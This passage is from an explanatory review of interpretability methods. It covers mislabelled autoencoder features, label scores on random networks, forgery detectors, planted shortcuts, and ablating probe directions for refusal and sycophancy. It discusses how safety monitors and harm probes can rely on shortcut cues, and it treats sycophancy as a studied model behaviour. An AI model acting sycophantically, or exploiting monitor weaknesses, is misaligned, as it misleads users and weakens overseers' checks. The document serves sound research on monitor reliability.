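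The strongest feature had an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive except in the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those prompts (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). A reader could easily conclude that ordinary keys had activated a concept from cryptography, which then disrupted the model's answer.

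None of the prompts concerns encryption, so they are counterexamples to the label. The feature seems to respond to the word "keys" in any sense. If the feature caused the errors, ablating it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a change of one prompt. As a control, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained classifiers to predict the model's failures. A classifier using the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.929, and one using the top 100 features reached 0.927, so the features made the signal readable without adding predictive power.

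They also repeated the search with five random seeds, each drawing a new set of prompts. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the cryptography feature came first in only one of the five runs. Three other features came first in the other four, and all three had been in the top five of the original run with almost the same effect sizes. The ranking was unstable partly because the leading features were nearly tied. If they all respond to "keys", that would also explain why removing one changed so little. Removing the whole group would be a better test.

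All five seeds were run with the same autoencoder, so the results can't show whether a second autoencoder would contain the same feature. Testing that would require training another autoencoder from different starting weights and looking for a feature that is active on the same texts.

Changing the object in the sentence is enough to reveal the behavioural result, without an autoencoder. In ordinary English, "the keys to" often continues with "the house", which may explain the result, because the scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure.

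### Good labels for an untrained network

Researchers usually grade feature labels automatically. A language model describes a feature after seeing texts that activate it, and a language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. One version of the cryptography label scored 96 out of 100 with this kind of method.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests whether such scores show that a model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the label scores were similar for the trained and random versions. They overlapped for the largest model, and the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. In a control where each token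 got a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

One possible explanation is that even a network with random weights gives the word "keys" a consistent pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can find and a language model can describe correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks were mostly active on one token or a few. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random networks. A high label score therefore shows that the description predicts the feature's activity, and a feature that only detects the word "bomb" could get one.

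Karvonen and colleagues similarly compared trained and random versions of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but tests built on known concepts, including the removal of spurious correlations, showed a clearer difference. The random model scored better on one of their other measures, which they attribute to its probes starting with lower accuracy.

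Their ordinary probes on the full activations averaged 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, across tasks such as recognising topics and professions. Much of the probes' accuracy therefore did not depend on anything the model had learned. A developer could run the same check on a harm probe by training another on a random copy of the language model. If that probe did nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects a learned concept of harm.

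### Two forgery detectors and nine findings

A finding that passes every control may still hold for only one network. A project on forged speech tested this with two detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, which classify recordings as real or fake. Their final stages have the same design, and both were trained on the same labelled recordings. AASIST begins with a small set of fixed frequency filters, while SSL-AASIST begins with a pretrained speech encoder of about 300 million parameters.

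The researcher asked nine questions about how the detector AASIST works, then asked the same questions about a second detector, SSL-AASIST. Three questions had the same answer for both, one had the same answer only under some conditions, three had opposite answers, and two made no sense for SSL-AASIST. For instance, the question of which frequencies carry the evidence of forgery doesn't apply to SSL-AASIST, because its internal units don't correspond to frequencies.

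One of the reversals involved the final score, which is a sum of contributions from five blocks of activations, so the researcher could calculate each block's share exactly. One block supplied 29% of the score difference between real and fake speech in AASIST but 7% in SSL-AASIST. Another reversal appeared on a new collection of recordings, where both detectors rejected most of the real speech. Moving the decision threshold cut SSL-AASIST's error rate from 28.7% to 4.2%, but it cut AASIST's only from 37.4% to 28.9% because AASIST's activations no longer separated real from fake speech well.

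Two detectors are too few to show how often such findings transfer, and the researcher ran several of the tests on SSL-AASIST with only one seed. The detectors' developers had also altered the training audio in different ways, so the encoder may not explain every difference. Still, the detectors differed despite being closely related networks, so a developer who retrains a safety predictor would be unwise to assume that an old audit still applies.

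### Planted shortcuts and attribution maps

In most audits, nobody knows which cue the model relies on, so nobody can tell whether the audit found it. Researchers can solve this by planting a shortcut, as in the artificial driving scenes where the mock planner braked for mailboxes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes such a test for attribution maps, which score each word of an input by its contribution to the model's output.

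They took film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and inserted two made-up words into some of them. When both words appeared, their order determined the label. A version of the language model BERT trained on this data classified all the altered test sentences correctly, while one trained on the original sentences did no better than chance on them. The first model must therefore have used the made-up words. The test then measured how many of the top-ranked words in each map were the made-up ones.

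| Attribution method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

Gradient L2 scores a word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent it. It is one of the simplest methods, and in these tests it always ranked both planted words at the top. But a method that works for one model may fail on another, and text length and settings also affected the results. These methods found single-word shortcuts easily but had more trouble with shortcuts based on pairs of words.

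Even a perfect map would have shown that the two words mattered but not that their order did. Filippova and Ebert also say that the test needs repeating for shortcuts that are not particular words, such as those based on syntax. The position and length cues in agent monitors are also shortcuts of this kind, since they don't depend on any single word.

### What removing a direction can prove

Most safety probes rely on one direction in the activations, with no list of named features to read. To test whether the model uses that direction, researchers often remove it:

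h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The product h · w measures how far the activations extend along w. Subtracting (h · w)w from h gives h′, which keeps everything at right angles to w. Because h′ · w is zero, the original probe gives every input the same score.

A 2026 post argues that this is the missing check for safety probes. It distinguishes three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering the model by pushing its activations along the direction, and silencing the behaviour by removing the direction. Developers usually test the first two. But a large enough push along a direction that merely correlates with the behaviour can also change the output, so the post concludes that only removal shows whether the model needs the direction.

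The study tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in several open models, computing them both as the difference between average activations with and without the behaviour and as the weights of a logistic regression. For refusal in Gemma 2, removing the regression direction lowered the refusal rate as intended, but removing the difference direction raised it by 3 points. For sycophancy in Llama 3, removing the difference direction worked and removing the regression direction had no effect.

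The author suggests that the difference in averages can include a confound, such as formality or sentence length. When the author removed the main direction of variation within each class and recomputed the difference, the effect for Gemma 2 changed from +3 to −17 points. The speech project found a similar problem with accurate probes. In one part of AASIST, pushing a real recording's activations along the probe's direction left its score for being real at 0.997, while an equal push along the difference in averages lowered it to 0.033. Elsewhere in the two detectors, the probe's direction sometimes worked but needed a push about twice as large.

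### A two-dimensional example

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place, so the result can't show whether the model needed it. Suppose y is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the model stores it twice:

h = (y, y)

If the probe uses only the first number, then w = (1, 0), and removing this direction leaves

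h′ = (0, y)

The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on h′ can classify every request correctly using the second number. The model's behaviour depends on what its later layers do.

| Later layers use | Effect of removing w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| The first number | The model can no longer tell the requests apart |
| The second number | No change |
| The sign of the average | No change, because y/2 has the same sign as y |

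A drop in performance does not show that the information is gone, since the model in the first row fails while the information is still available. In the third row, the model was using the direction but does just as well without it, so a model may have used a direction even if removing it does not hurt performance.

The result also depends on which probe the researcher trained. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight has w = (1, 1)/√2, and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), from which no probe can recover any information. The copies in a real model differ in scale and noise, so one direction is unlikely to capture them all.

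### Refitting the probe

Jiang's remedy is to train a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. He tested this on small networks that had to track a running property of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After he removed one direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

He then repeated the procedure, removing each new probe's direction until no linear probe did better than chance or he reached a limit of 100 directions out of 128. He removed the whole set from the running model and measured the loss as

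(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about reordering items, removing a single direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the models hardly used this information, whereas the second test indicates that they depended on it heavily.

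The method also has limits, and none of the experiments involved a safety probe. On a third task, which involved nested brackets, removing 100 random directions also damaged performance, so the comparison was informative only when fewer directions were removed. In two larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached the point where linear probes failed. A model could also store the information in a form that no linear probe can detect. That might explain one run on the odd-or-even task, in which Jiang removed 23 directions and new probes fell to chance accuracy, but the model's performance did not change.

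The two arguments are compatible if each result is taken to show no more than it can:

| After removal | A new probe still works | A new probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | The model is sensitive to this direction | The model probably needed the information in linear form at this layer |
| Behaviour stays the same | Nothing follows about whether the model uses the information | The model did not need it in linear form at this layer |

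Both entries in the top row also require a control in which removing the same number of random directions has little effect. With that control, the 2026 post's successful removals are evidence that refusal and sycophancy depend on the directions it found. Its failures are harder to interpret. The post recommends raising an alarm in such cases, which is supposed to mean that removing any linear direction at that layer would not stop the behaviour, but the procedure raises it after testing only one direction. The GPT-2 audit has the same weakness, as does Fomin's experiment, in which blanking 14 apparent shortcut features in a harm probe barely changed its AUROC. SHIFT came closer to a refit, because Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier after the removal and could check whether it went back to using gender.

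Even if removing a direction changes the model's behavior as expected, the direction's label may still be wrong. If a language model refuses requests partly because they contain alarming words, removing a direction for alarming words will make it refuse less often, and the direction will look like a representation of harm. Only counterexamples, such as a harmless question about killing a Python process, can distinguish a direction for alarming words from one for harm.

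A monitor can also be accurate without passing the removal test, because it can detect the behaviour through a feature that the model never uses, as a thermometer detects a fever without causing it. A developer who plans to change the model's behaviour through the probe's direction needs the removal test. For one who only wants to raise an alarm, matched pairs and held-out datasets are more important, because they test whether the feature and the behaviour still occur together in new conditions.
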